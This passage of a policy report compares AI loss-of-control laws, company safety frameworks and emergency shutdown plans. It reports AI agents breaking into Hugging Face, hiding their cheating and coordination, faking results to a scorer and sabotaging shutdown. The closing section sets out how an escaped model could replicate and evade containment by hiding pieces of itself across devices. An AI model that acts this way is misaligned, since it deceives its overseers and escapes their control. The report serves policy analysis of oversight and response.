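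Neither draft had become law by early December. On uncontrollable AI, the House version would suspend state rules temporarily, while the Senate version would replace a duty to report with a power to stop a release. November's midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to remain after the elections but think a federal standard could follow.

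### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Stix and colleagues point out that developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice have to assess and reduce the risk of losing control.

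Under the Code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and then tests the model against that level. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, or else restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Among the rules already in force, this comes closest to a red line, although each developer proposes its own line.

A developer's deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying out its own weights), and ten days for a death. The five-day rule matters most here because it can apply when nobody has been hurt.

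The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

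Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one. Under the first, the system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Under the second, it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

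The first definition is wider than the bill's title suggests, because the word "matches" would also cover a system about as capable as a person.

The bill also targets abilities that its sponsors see as precursors of superintelligence. The summary lists two, subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. According to the summary, a new cabinet-level agency would supervise the removal of such abilities. According to a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, the bill would instead outlaw the systems that have them, which would mean a developer had to destroy a model rather than retrain it.

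The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The evidence supports this if a single instance in a test counts as having the trait, since OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown program and other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors could reply that this is why they want a pause. But a workable rule would still have to specify a test and an allowable rate, for example how often a model may resist shutdown and under what instructions.

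Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would stop development of the most advanced systems until the agency had written its rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company.

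| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides first | What must follow | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Loss of control that causes death or injury, or certain kinds of deception | The developer | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The developer | A report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million, then $3 million |
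| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Risk above the level the developer has set, or a serious incident | The developer, supervised by the Commission | Safeguards or no release; a report within 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Superintelligence or listed dangerous abilities | A new federal agency | Removal of the ability, or destruction of the system | 20 years in prison; dissolution |

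### Which rules would have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the deception clause of SB 53 could apply. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, so that clause might fit. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking rather than deception.

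OpenAI would still have had arguments against reporting. The faked results that outside investigators found were aimed at an automatic scorer, which may not count as part of the company's "controls or monitoring". The deception also has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material. A cautious company would report the incident, but another could conclude that the law didn't require it to. The duty to report would also apply only if the models had passed the 10²⁶ threshold.

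New York's original wording would have fitted better because it required evidence of increased risk, but not deception or injury. The final version has the same gaps as California's and was not yet in force.

The EU Code fits the incident most easily because it explicitly covers cyberattacks. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. However, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The AI Act mainly regulates models that developers put on the European market, so lawyers could dispute whether the duty covered this one.

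The Sanders-Casar bill would have applied earliest, because its pause would probably have stopped the training runs in which the trouble began. It would also have stopped a lot of harmless work.

Reporting deadlines would have done little to prevent the attack. California's deadline would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. Under New York's "reasonable belief" test, the reporting period might have begun on 27 June, when responders first investigated the agents. A report would then have been due by 30 June, more than a week before the break-in, but only if staff had recognised that they were seeing a critical safety incident. No deadline helps when the developer has not noticed the incident, as happened with Anthropic's in January.

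### What the companies promise

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company's thresholds can matter more than the state's definition of an incident. The leading companies define different thresholds and promise different responses.

| Company | Threshold that bears on control | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | "Critical" capability in hacking or in AI self-improvement | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards suited to that level |
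| Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025) | Enough awareness of its situation, and enough stealth, that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control | Extra safeguards, starting with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
| Anthropic (policy since February 2026) | An early-warning level for AI that speeds up AI research | A published assessment of the risk, with no promise to pause alone |

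Google DeepMind's threshold is the most direct of the three. Stix and colleagues cite it as an example of a company committing to assess abilities that could help a model "undermine human control". It is also the hardest to test, because a model that is good at stealth may also be good at hiding that ability. OpenAI's hacking threshold is easier to check, but it covers only one of the abilities a model would need to escape control.

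### Do company lines hold?

OpenAI rated both of its Astra models "Critical" for hacking, but GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the public, with safeguards. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the 2025 framework lets development continue once the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is suitable. A "Critical" rating therefore calls for more protection but doesn't forbid the model, as a red line would.

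The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The least careful company could still influence the standards of the others.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause unilaterally, under which it would not train or release more capable models until it had the safeguards they required. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe.

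That is a serious argument if rivals would continue and a careful company's work makes the whole field safer. But every company can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody stops. It also weakens the original commitment in the only situation where a promise to pause is needed, which is when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced precautionary slowdowns in September, so companies evidently can slow down without a binding rule, but outsiders can't predict when they will.

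*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

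OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model, supports the second point.

State law gives the public little information about models that developers use only internally. A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others, but not when only its own staff use it. For internal models, California requires the developer to write the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential.

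California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a danger. The staff must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. This part of the law does not list journalists as permitted recipients, and it does not cover engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents.

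### Who should have to prove what?

Under both state laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval, and the state has to prove a violation afterwards. The Sanders-Casar bill would reverse this for advanced systems by requiring approval before release. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for loss of control.

Suppose that after every available test, experts think there is a 5% chance that people could not stop a certain model. If a regulator has to show that the model is more likely than not to be uncontrollable, the release goes ahead. On the same evidence, the model stays in the laboratory if the developer has to show with 99% confidence that people can control it. The two rules would also give different results for any other estimate between 1% and 50%.

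There are two good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. First, it has the model, the records and the staff, so it can produce evidence far more cheaply than a regulator can. Second, it would have a reason to look for problems and invent better tests, because it could not sell its product without convincing evidence. When the regulator has the burden, a developer that looks for problems may only help build the case against itself. Medicines regulators put the burden on the manufacturer for similar reasons.

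But a drug company can run a clinical trial, whereas no test yet shows convincingly that a model would remain under control in every situation it might meet. METR thought Anthropic's risk report fell well short of showing this, though METR agreed that the risk was probably low. A law that demanded high confidence today might work as a ban on the most capable models. Legislators who want a ban should say so openly instead of presenting it as a test that developers could pass.

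A shifting burden of proof would be less drastic, and SB 53 already uses one in whistleblower disputes. An employee must first show that reporting a danger probably contributed to a punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Legislators could treat control the same way. A regulator would first have to show a specific warning sign, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission or disabling its off switch. The developer would then have to keep the model offline until it had shown what happened and that its fix worked. Under such a rule, OpenAI could not simply have resumed its tests on 7 July. But the rule only works if the regulator hears about the warning sign, which would take broader reporting than California or New York requires. It would also not prevent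 a catastrophe that was a model's first visible failure.

### Responding after control is lost

Governments also need plans for when every rule has failed. Gruetzemacher describes RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness as focusing on whether organisations are ready and can coordinate. He builds on that work by matching responses to the kind and severity of the incident. In his framework, people detect the incident, verify it, contain the system, neutralise the threat and then recover.

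If one of the circuit breakers he proposes for accidents fails, it should disconnect the systems rather than leave them running. If an AI actively resists control, people should respond with deliberate, escalating steps, because the AI may adapt to each one. They should keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Containment targets what an AI system needs to keep operating, including data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The times below are rough estimates, based on how the incidents of 2026 unfolded and on who would have to act.

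| Class | Measures against an AI that resists control | What must already be in place | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation, up to shutting one data centre | A tested off switch and staff with authority to use it | Minutes to hours |
| 1 | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of networks, often across borders | Legal powers, agreed procedures and contacts at each operator | Hours with prior agreement, days without |
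| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Very strong verification, approval from the highest level, and stocks of food and medicine | Days to verify and decide, after years of preparation |

The easiest measures work only early in an escape. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few machines that people can identify. If a single escaped model replicated at the speed seen in Palisade's experiment, and one attempt in three succeeded, it could become about 2,000 copies in a day, though better-defended servers would slow it down. If a developer took the full 24 hours California allows for the most urgent alerts, a Class 0 problem could become a Class 1 problem in that time.

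Class 1 measures also depend on the authorities being able to reach the machines involved. A system that had spread to home computers might survive the closure of every large data centre. Gruetzemacher cites work by Vermeer, also at RAND, which found that shutting down the whole internet would be particularly difficult. A partial shutdown could still slow a system's spread, though copies elsewhere would probably persist.

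Containing a system doesn't remove the threat, which returns if a copy survives and people restore the network. OpenAI had this problem on a small scale in July, when agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

A hostile system could make this much harder by hiding pieces of itself on many devices, with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles them when restrictions end. Vermeer has suggested building a specialised AI to hunt down the copies. Gruetzemacher warns that this AI might need to be as unconstrained as the system it was hunting, which would add a second system to worry about. The surest alternative is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, at enormous cost.

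Class 2 is a last resort because cutting off electricity could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher wants officials to have extremely high confidence before they order it, but admits they may not be able to reach it quickly. Backup power for hospitals and reserves of food and medicine would reduce the harm from a mistaken shutdown, so officials could act sooner, on weaker evidence.
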